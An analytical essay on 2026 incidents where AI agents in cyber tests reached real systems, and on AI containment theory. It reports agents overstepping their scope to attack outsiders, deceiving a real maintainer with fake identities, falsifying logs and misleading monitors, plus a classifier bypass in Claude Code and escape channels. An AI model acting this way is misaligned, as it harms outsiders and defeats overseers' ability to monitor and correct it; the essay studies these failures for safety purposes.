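In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been wrong about their situation because their testers had misinformed them. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote, and it identified two faults in the models themselves. One, which it called biased reasoning, was interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task when doing so could cause harm.

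The change is based mostly on experiments with Mythos 5. Researchers took each piece of output the model had seen during the incident and showed it on its own to a fresh copy of the model. The fresh copies judged 79% of these pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only about 1% of its steps, so it could recognise the evidence but rarely did so during the task.

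The researchers also replayed the run from a point just before the model committed to publishing the package, and edited the evidence it saw. When they strengthened the signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model said it was real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model took the next step towards the attack in about 45% of replays, whichever evidence it saw. If the false belief had been driving the attack, correcting that belief should have made the model less likely to take that step.

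When a blunter correction in the output stated that the host was live on the public internet, the model never went ahead with the upload as planned. In 22% of replays, however, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The model apparently had some tendency to leave real targets alone, but it took an explicit statement that the target was real to trigger it.

Reminders about the limits of the task quickly lost their effect. Anthropic inserted a message at different distances from a harmful step. The message said that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

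| Model's own turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The original run had almost 1,900 steps. If an instruction loses half its effect within three turns, a rule at the top of the prompt may have little effect by the time the model makes a critical decision. This is a reason to enforce the rule outside the model, on the network, where the number of steps makes no difference. However, the experiment may exaggerate the decline, because the replays began when the model was already mid-attack.

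These tests have other weaknesses. AI graders classified most of the answers, and the wording of a question affected the replies. When researchers told Mythos 5 that its operators would not see its answer, it acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise. This could mean that it was hiding doubts from its operators, or only that the change in wording affected its answers.

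The results for the other two models were somewhat different. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue the attack when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it, which suggests that its main error was about whether it had permission. The research model continued in most replays, so its good behaviour in the original July run may have been luck.

Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, detected the behaviour reliably. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it was misled by the model's repeated statements that the internet was simulated. A monitor that relies on the agent's account of its situation will repeat the agent's errors, so it needs independent information about what is real, such as a record of which addresses the machine has contacted.

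### The internet by design at the UK institute

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two practice networks. The testers gave the agents internet access from the start so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a skilled human attacker. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, aimed at real people and organisations.

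Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The difference is large, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for using the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using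 sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour on a real person without specific instructions. The institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed, but it acknowledged that in several cases only an alert person had stopped the agent.

No agent escaped from its sandbox or attacked the institute's own systems. The sandbox worked as designed, but it did not protect the maintainer, because the agent reached them through a permitted connection.

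The institute responded faster than the two companies. On the morning of 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. They ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, so it had gone on for up to three days. The alert came from general security monitoring, and the test had no monitoring of its own.

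Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote "It happened again" when AISI's account appeared in early August. OpenAI had announced its incident on 21 July, and Anthropic had halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days before AISI's agents first went out of bounds. AISI concedes that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a specific justification before a test can have internet access.

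Some of the causes resemble those at OpenAI. The challenge was hard, and in several runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve it without going outside the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary. But the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs agents behaved the same way even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

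### The three cases side by side

The last row of the table sorts the cases by the three causes of a breach given earlier: a goal of the system's own, persistence, or a mistake.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The barrier to the internet | Broken, through flaws in a shared internal service | Left open by mistake | Never there, because testers allowed access |
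| What the agents believed | That the attack was outside their task, and that a scorer would check their methods | Mostly that the internet was simulated, though Opus 4.7 recognised a real company | Unclear |
| Who noticed, and when | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI made the link on 20 July | Anthropic, on 24 July and in August, by searching old records | The institute's security team, on 28 July |
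| Delay | Nine days from the first break-in at Hugging Face to the link | Up to about three months for the first three incidents, seven for the fourth | Up to three days |
| Cooperation between agents | About 1,200 agents exchanged messages | None | Some agents reused what others had left behind |
| Most likely cause | Persistence, with a mistake about the scoring | A mistake about what was real, which persistence seems to have kept alive | Persistence; the role of mistakes is uncertain |

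The first row determines what would have prevented each incident. Anthropic needed only to check whether its partner's machines could reach the internet, which would have taken minutes. The institute could have approved a short list of download sites. OpenAI had a harder problem because its agents found flaws that the software's makers did not know about. It needed the redesign described earlier.

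The delays are at least as worrying as the missing barriers. In most of these cases, the records showed what had happened, but nobody was reading them. OpenAI received alerts in June and July, yet it still learned what its agents had done partly because the victim had already published an account. If the agents had chosen a company with weaker security than Hugging Face, the attack might have lasted longer.

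The two incident rates aren't comparable because they cover different kinds of runs. Agents went out of bounds in about 8% of the institute's runs, all of which had open internet access and a difficult task. Anthropic's July count includes six runs, about one in 23,500 of those it searched, but it searched every run in which a model might have reached the internet, and in most of them the model probably never could.

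Other testers have also begun checking for such incidents. METR (2026) wrote on 31 August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. That is mildly reassuring, although Anthropic's initial scan missed an incident.

### Bad testing or misaligned models?

One reading of these events is that the testers failed. They told capable models to attack something, removed the usual safeguards, set tasks that were impossible or badly specified, and did not secure the network. Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the machines had been offline as intended. OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and harness that its customers get and found, in preliminary tests, that the agents' tendency to attack outside systems could drop more than a hundredfold. No company reported a model pursuing any goal other than success in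 its test. On this reading, the incidents are much better evidence of carelessness at the laboratories than of how the same models behave in ordinary use.

On the other reading, the models were misaligned, and the testers' mistakes merely gave them the opportunity. We would expect a person taking a hacking exam to stop and tell someone if they found that the network led to a real company. The agents at OpenAI knew they were out of bounds. Wijk and colleagues quote one that reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined in. The reviewers searched about 1,300 transcripts and found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. The agents on the board were not typical, since they had usually found it while looking for ways to cheat,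 but hundreds of them still made the same choice.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had also started to make their own records unreliable. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent had made the log show something other than the command it ran. All of these were small trials, and the agents wanted to deceive an automated scorer they imagined, not people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with what Wijk and colleagues found, because they were reading transcripts that OpenAI had supplied.

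Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. After other agents urged it to, one of them agreed to end its run early for an experiment, even though it had a large budget left. The test didn't require this, and its operators hadn't asked for it. An agent that was merely too keen to finish its task would not have acted this way. OpenAI says that it trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and that the habit carried over to the message board. That seems more likely than a hidden goal, but it means that a group of agents can acquire a shared aim that no operator gave them. Of all these cases, this one comes closest to the first of the three causes.

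The agents did have some scruples. One considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and first asked for consent on the message board. Another agent vetoed the email because it would amount to manipulating a real person, and the first complied. Both were taking part in a hacking campaign at the time. Their training had apparently taught them some specific limits but not the general principle of leaving outsiders alone.

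Both readings are partly right. Working barriers would have prevented the harm, so these were containment failures whatever the models were like. But most of these models also behaved badly when no barrier stopped them. The operational reading was most plausible for Anthropic's incidents, where the testers had given the models false information, but Anthropic itself abandoned that reading after looking more closely, though it had little to gain from doing so.

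It is harder to tell whether newer models are safer. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the later Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the newer models had first said that the environment was simulated, and this time they were correct. Their lower rate could be due to better training, or they could have behaved better because they recognised a test. Anthropic and the UK institute disagree on this point, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In September, METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incident period, which OpenAI's reviewers did not have.

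## Why must containment be built before systems are powerful?

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute all tightened their barriers after agents had already reached outsiders. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy had urged developers a decade earlier to do this work long before they had a system that needed it. Their argument has four premises:

1. People learn what a new system can do mainly by testing it.
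2. If the system turns out to be very capable, the test is itself dangerous.
3. Secure software takes years to build and review.
4. Some failures allow no second attempt.

Nobody can tell what a model is able to do by inspecting its weights, and even testing may not settle the question. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June, it ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on its abilities, but the model did too well for the tasks to establish a limit. METR instead relied on past trends and a little information from Anthropic, and judged the model to be a roughly normal step forward. Trends can therefore give developers some warning, but *The AGI Containment Problem* says that the first system with human-level general intelligence may emerge unexpectedly from a design meant for narrower tasks, and that its developers might then run it without suitable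 precautions.

The danger of a test depends on what it lets the system do. A model that answers exam questions without tools can do little harm, whereas a test of hacking ability has to let the model hack something. Developers can begin with the safer tests and take more care if the model does very well. However, a written exam can't show what an agent will do five hundred steps into a long task, so developers eventually have to run the agent on one. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities.

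Secure software takes a long time to build because many independent experts have to attack it repeatedly, and its makers have to repair it after each round. Changes that depend on common standards or new hardware take even longer. Suppose a container needs three years of building and review, but its developers realise they need it only six months in advance. They must then either wait two and a half years or run their tests behind barriers that nobody has finished checking. AI may shorten the review, since OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. But even if the work took one year instead of three, the container would be six months late.

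The premise is only that some failures will not allow a second attempt. The 2026 incidents allowed one because Hugging Face shut the agents out and OpenAI could rebuild its systems. The clearest candidate for a failure that wouldn't is a system that has spread across the world, which Vermeer concluded existing tools probably couldn't reverse. This is the least tested of the premises, but the argument works even if such a failure is unlikely, as long as it would be bad enough to make learning by trial and error a poor plan.

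Together, the premises create a problem for careful developers, which *The AGI Containment Problem* describes this way: "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves". A developer who already has a container avoids this problem, because they can decide where to run a system without first knowing how capable it is.

### What light, medium and heavy containment cost

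The grades of light, medium and heavy containment originally measured only how much the containment burdened a project. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues added that, for heavy containment, there must also be strong theoretical reasons to believe that even a superintelligence could not get around it. This requirement matters because containment that heavily burdens a project isn't necessarily secure.

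| Grade | Example | Cost | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | A ready-made sandbox or firewall | About the effort of adding a software library | Research that seems far from human-level systems |
| Medium | Independent supervisors who watch in real time and face regular drills | A noticeable slowdown, but within the same order of magnitude | Projects that know they may be near human level |
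| Heavy | An output limited to a few yes-or-no answers | The loss of most of the system's usefulness | A possible superintelligence |

Light containment can be useful to a group that does not expect a breakthrough, because the containment may only need to hold the system until someone notices that one has happened.

The medium grade, "within the same order of magnitude," is very wide. It covers both a measure that adds 20% to a project's costs and one that multiplies them by nine, and no company would regard these as similar.

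Babcock and colleagues predicted that competing developers would refuse heavy containment measures, citing *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman. That paper presents a mathematical model of a race in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

### What laboratories gave up in 2026

The events of 2026 partly test this prediction. The halt to Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's two training pauses and both companies' move to offline research models all had drawbacks.

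OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had meant "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give an amount. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company says it will not bill customers for the extra computing power its monitoring uses. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that much of the research on cybersecurity and on Astra, a then-unreleased OpenAI model, had to wait for a stricter security standard even after the two-week pause.

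OpenAI's pauses of two weeks and 11 days add up to about 7% of a year, and they affected only part of its training. That burden is at the low end of moderate. Neither company has announced anything like encrypted computation or a model that can only answer yes or no. So the prediction has held, but the test was weak because neither company said it had a model that needed heavy containment.

OpenAI also had a written policy that required it to pause development if a model posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and it determined that Astra did. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety. The company said that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, though the attack had made them more urgent. The pause suggests that a rule written in calmer times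 can hold under competition, though it lasted only two weeks.

The third version of Anthropic's safety policy, by contrast, dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own if the company could not show that risks were under control. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also argued that a company has far more influence over the rest of the industry at the frontier. If he is right, any precaution that loses Anthropic its lead also reduces its influence, which is close to the pressure that Babcock and colleagues described.

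Anthropic still accepted some delay. In August it said it didn't need to slow down, but by late September both companies had reported slowing their reinforcement learning (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). In November, a spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

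A company can pause briefly and still develop AI much faster overall. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. At that speed, a company could stop for a month and still finish the year far ahead of its old schedule. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, who argued that laboratories need to give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay. The article adds that market pressure will partly determine how long such efforts last.

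### Could early work be wasted, or do harm?

Containment can be designed before anyone has seen the system it will hold, because most of what a container has to do is the same whatever runs inside it. Engineers created gVisor and Kata Containers in the late 2010s mainly to keep cloud customers' programs apart, and both were still worth repairing when OpenAI's models found flaws in isolation software in 2026. A barrier designed this early may still turn out to be useless, and some early advice did age badly. For example, hiding information about the container makes little sense for a model trained on the public web. Babcock and colleagues similarly advised researchers to start with tripwires that don't depend on a system's algorithms and postpone those that do.

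Early barriers can be weaker than they seem because people test them against the systems they already have. OpenAI reports that its previous models would stop and return to the user when they hit a sandbox restriction, while a newer, more persistent model often kept looking for a way around it. A sandbox that had held every earlier model might never have faced a determined attempt to break it. Early testing therefore needs attackers who are better than current models, such as human security researchers.

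Containment may also create false confidence. Suppose a new barrier cuts the chance of a serious escape in each test by four fifths. If researchers then feel safe enough to run ten times as many dangerous tests, the expected number of escapes doubles. People could also use a good container to justify a project that would otherwise have looked too risky.

Laboratories were already running the tests of 2026 behind weak barriers, so doing without containers would not have prevented those tests. A laboratory can limit the problem by stating which abilities a container has withstood and which test results would end its use. This is difficult. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Until such methods exist, developers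 will have to guess how far to trust a container, and they may trust it too much when they have a product to release.

Researchers will need tests that a model can't tamper with to find out whether it is aligned, because an aligned model and one that has learned to look aligned may get the same scores. Cotra points out that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, and that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Some people would rather see the effort go into alignment, which would make most barriers unnecessary if it succeeded. Monitoring does use computing power that alignment researchers could use, but those researchers would still need tamper-proof tests.

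The state of alignment is also a poor reason to give up on barriers. In November 2025, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). The incidents of 2026 followed within a year. OpenAI's plan after the breach includes both alignment and containment. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists the four parts as security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response.

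### How the predictions of 2016 and 2017 fared

The Mario example was a better guide than it may have seemed in 2016, since OpenAI's agents also broke out of a restricted environment to get a test result. Researchers kept finding serious vulnerabilities in sandboxing products, as predicted in the 2017 paper. Staff also let a test continue after a correct alarm. Red-teaming with an attacker in the system's position has become normal practice, though the attackers are now usually models rather than people.

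Some other developments came sooner than expected. *The AGI Containment Problem* said it "could be many decades" before a system was smart enough to be concerning, but the first serious incidents came ten years later. The 2017 paper did warn against relying on such forecasts. It cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, nine years before the first reactor ran. Tripwires that look for dangerous plans also became possible much sooner than Babcock and colleagues expected.

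The papers were furthest off about the setting. Babcock and colleagues were mainly concerned with a system kept under laboratory conditions, in a single data centre with no internet connection, where a very small, carefully screened staff would talk to it. In 2026, developers were testing agents with live internet access and selling the public access to closely related models. The papers warned about researchers who would break a restriction to get their work done. In the UK institute's tests, nobody had to break a restriction to connect the agents to the internet, because internet access was standard at the time, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

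Some correct warnings were available for years but had little effect. The 2016 paper, for example, advised cutting test machines off from the internet and guarding the routes that bypass several layers of protection at once. Developers had reason to put this work off, since it slowed research and nothing serious had yet gone wrong.

The tools people use to inspect a system are a good example of this neglect. The paper proposed a "hardened" debugger in 2016 because ordinary debuggers (programs for examining other programs as they run) may contain flaws that let a hostile program escape or display false information. Ten years later, Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, made much the same request for AI transcripts. He asks developers to treat everything an agent writes as untrusted input, and to protect the systems that record and display it as security-critical infrastructure.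 He writes that current models still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, so there may be time to do this before it is urgent.

Detection has improved faster than response. In an OpenAI case that Rein links to, an agent used the internet's domain name system to reach an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it.

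### How far does present safety rest on barriers?

Anthropic regularly reports on how much danger its models pose. In the August 2026 report, it raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. It then discusses how well aligned the models are, and turns last to safeguards such as monitoring and sandboxing, which serve as a backstop. The report considers it "likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from faults that Anthropic knows about or that appear only in some contexts. It considers this only "somewhat likely" for an unknown fault that affects all of a model's behaviour. Containment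 researchers have worried most about systems with this kind of fault.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

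The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed any part, but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's review.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial assessment of the risk that agents inside a company might start running without permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in February and March 2026. Rein, who worked inside Anthropic as the attacker, found overly broad permissions, unmonitored cloud jobs, and monitors that were trivial to fool, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). He also found that the models were "comically bad" at key parts of the process, which kept them from doing meaningful damage.

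If AI systems stay contained mainly because their abilities are limited, each new model removes some of that protection. Evaluators also need to be able to measure those abilities, which METR could not fully do for Mythos 5 in June. A laboratory that cannot fully measure what its model can do may not know when it has begun to depend on its containment barriers.

Some employees think that point has arrived. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many staff no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, and that these models have been difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests. Some sources described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the monitors. Some insiders think the problems are fixable, while others want training to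 stop.

These accounts are anonymous and don't describe a particular test in enough detail for an outsider to judge it. They still deserve weight because there are many of them and the companies did not deny the difficulty in their replies. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That is a fair answer to people who would keep the most capable models off the market, since a company that reserves a model for its own researchers still has to contain it.

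### What the law asks of developers

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

The statute defines a critical incident narrowly. It covers losing control of a model, or someone tampering with or stealing its weights, if this causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into a company's computer systems and stole passwords but injured nobody might not fit any of these categories.

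The duty to publish a framework is also limited because what the law demands depends partly on what a company chose to promise. Twelve companies published frameworks after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that new laws increasingly build these documents into their reporting requirements. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic whose complaints Mowshowitz lists, objects that the company wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with nothing binding about models it uses internally. Amodei defended this too, citing flexibility.

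The European Union has stronger powers. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access, and fine their providers since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

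The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had already asked the two companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

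The same article reports that some lawyers think the Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research. The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could argue either way about a test that its operators meant to keep inside a simulation but that accidentally reached real companies. It may also matter whether the model was already on sale. If the exemption applies, the Act will not cover a new model's first tests, when its developers know least about what it can do.

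## Can a superintelligent system be contained at all?

The models of 2026 still fail at some of the steps needed to escape. A superintelligence might complete every step, and some writers conclude that no container could hold one. Most argue informally, but one group has offered a mathematical proof.

### A proof from computability theory

Computability theory is the branch of mathematics that studies which problems computer programs can solve. Its best-known result concerns the halting problem, the task of determining from a program and its input whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The prediction would be wrong, so the checker can't exist.

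Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use this result against containment. They describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes in the state of the world, D, and acts on the world according to its output. They split the containment problem into two parts:

- The harming problem is to write a function Harm(R, D) that returns "true" if running R on D would harm humans and "false" if it would not. It must always finish, and it must always be right.
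- The control problem is to write a function Control(R, D) that blocks R when Harm returns "true" and lets R run when Harm returns "false".

They then show that Harm can't exist:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, if T ever stops, carries out an instruction that harms people.
3. Running T harms nobody, because T is a pure calculation with no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T stops, and otherwise harms nobody.
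4. Run Harm on HaltHarm. "True" means that T stops, and "false" means that T runs for ever.
5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible.

For example, T might search for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and stop when it finds one. To decide whether HaltHarm is harmful, the checker would have to determine whether the conjecture is true.

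The theorem is that no algorithm can correctly sort every combination of program and input into harmful and harmless. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any program a computer can run, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. They conclude that no algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem. They also use a related result, Rice's theorem, to argue that no algorithm can tell in every case whether a program behaves in a superintelligent way, so people might not recognise a superintelligence when it arrived.

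### What the theorem leaves open

The proof doesn't require R to be intelligent. HaltHarm is just a calculation followed by a harmful instruction, and the same reasoning applies to a phone app. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this, noting that nobody can prove that opening an app won't start a nuclear war, yet people feel safe enough using their phones every day. They reasonably doubt that the same confidence is justified for a superintelligence, but their reason is that programs that learn are harder to predict, which the theorem doesn't show.

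Although the theorem rules out a checker that is always right, one that sometimes answers "I can't tell" is still possible. A container could run only the programs that such a checker has verified. It would block every harmful program, along with some harmless ones. Programmers already accept this tradeoff. The compiler for Rust, a memory-safe language, rejects some safe programs because it can't confirm that they handle memory safely. A container that refused every program would be completely safe but useless. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this solution by definition, because they require the control strategy to let the machine act when there is no reason to predict harm.

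They reply that verification works only for restricted kinds of program, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty can't be restricted in this way. This is a good objection to verifying a superintelligence deployed in the world. It has less force against a container for testing, where developers can limit the system to small tasks.

Most barriers also work without predicting what a program will do. An unplugged network cable blocks harmful and harmless messages alike. The proof itself relies on this kind of isolation in step 3, where T is safe to run because it has no connection to the world. HaltHarm would also be harmless if its harmful instruction had no such connection. The theorem therefore limits how well anyone can judge programs, while a sandbox or an air gap works by denying access. Using the results still requires judgement, because a person or a program has to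 decide what may leave the container.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an automatic mode in which a classifier judges whether each command is safe. Willison describes how the security researcher Johann Rehberger recently got the agent to unpack an archive and then run ordinary-looking code, which loaded a malicious file from the archive. By Rehberger's count, the attack worked 80% of the time. In a few runs, the classifier let the malicious program start and then blocked the agent's own attempt to stop it. Rehberger advised running such agents in a sandbox with restricted network access, so that safety does not depend on judging each command correctly.

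Researchers can also settle particular cases of a problem that has no general solution. Alfonseca and colleagues compare containment to the search for "busy beavers", the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before they stop. In 2021 they noted that about 40 programs with only five internal states were still unsettled. By 2024 an online collaboration had settled all the five-state cases with a computer-checked proof. However, the difficulty grows without limit as programs get larger, and an AI model is far larger than these programs. Proofs about whole models are therefore a long way off, and containment has to rely on proofs and tests of the barriers, which are much simpler than the systems inside them.

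### What the informal arguments depend on

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considered perfect containment impossible or pointless because observing a system lets information out. This argument applies only to perfect containment. It shows that a useful container must leak, but the size of the leak matters, and a container that releases one checked answer a day leaks far less than one with an open internet connection. Chalmers also thought that a superintelligence that wanted to leave a virtual world almost certainly would. That is a prediction about how capable such a system would be, and it doesn't follow from the argument about observation.

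*The leakproof singularity* (2009), an account of an earlier talk by Chalmers, gives reasons why isolating a developing AI would be unwise even if it worked. The AI might be too alien to communicate with, and it would probably regard people as its jailers. These objections assume that the AI develops in isolation. Current models learn from human writing before they are tested, so isolating them during a test would not make them alien.

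Vinge argues that confinement is impractical because a fast-thinking prisoner could steer its masters with advice. To do this, the prisoner must be able to pursue a plan from one conversation to the next. If the operators wipe the system's memory after every question, it may have plenty of time to think about each answer, but it can't build on how they reacted to the last one. Businesses would find such a system frustrating because they increasingly want agents that remember their work, and a long memory makes an agent much more like Vinge's prisoner.

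Yampolskiy (2020) makes the most sweeping claim in *On Controllability of AI*, where he argues that no method can give people full control over advanced AI. He regards restricted environments, off-switches and tripwires as temporary measures at best. He says that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before trying to solve it, and that nobody has done so for the control of AI.

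Yampolskiy studies the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution to it would also cover the easier cases. But even if nobody can control such a system, people might still be able to control one slightly more capable than its testers. Yampolskiy leaves the easier cases to future work, and agrees that a program that plays noughts and crosses is fully controllable. He also quotes Yudkowsky's warning that calling something impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of.

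Yampolskiy's argument depends mainly on the premise that partial safety is worthless when human extinction is at stake. If the chance of a disaster stayed at 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century would be 63%, so he is right that a small constant risk becomes a large one. But if the risk started at 1% and halved each year, the total would never reach 2%. The long-term danger therefore depends on whether the annual risk falls over time. Yampolskiy would expect it to rise as systems improve. That forecast is plausible, but the impossibility arguments don't establish it.

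### Physical limits and a finite supply of flaws

A superintelligent system would still need a physical path for any message it sent. Lampson observed in 1973 that a code can carry information over even a very faint signal. Claude Shannon had already worked out in 1948 how fast it can do so:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the most bits per second that a channel can carry reliably, B is its bandwidth (the range of frequencies it uses), and S/N is the signal strength relative to the noise. No code can exceed this limit, however clever its designer.

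Suppose a system with no network connection can vary its computer's power use, and someone outside can measure the changes. With a bandwidth of 10 hertz and noise a hundred times stronger than the signal, the channel can carry about 0.14 bits a second. At that rate, a 20-byte password would take 19 minutes to leak, while a one-terabyte file of model weights would take about 1.8 million years. Physical limits on the channel can therefore prevent a large model's weights from getting out, even if some smaller secrets leak.

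The formula applies only to channels that the engineers know about, and a system might discover others. Sourbut (2026) observes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that attackers sometimes breach even air-gapped systems, through ingenuity or with some help. But a computer can affect its surroundings in only so many ways, and a laboratory can measure heat, sound, radio emissions and power use without understanding the system's plans.

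A similar argument applies to software. Any fixed program has a finite number of flaws, and each repair removes one. Defenders have the source code and can start searching before the system they want to contain exists. Sourbut describes much of cyber defence as finding flaws at least as soon as attackers do. Defenders can now use AI models for the search, as OpenAI did when it tested its rebuilt environment.

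Defenders can estimate how many flaws they have missed with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws and another finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. If the teams worked independently, the program has about 40 × 30 / 20 = 60 flaws. They have found 50 between them, so about ten remain. But two teams that use closely related models will tend to find the same flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

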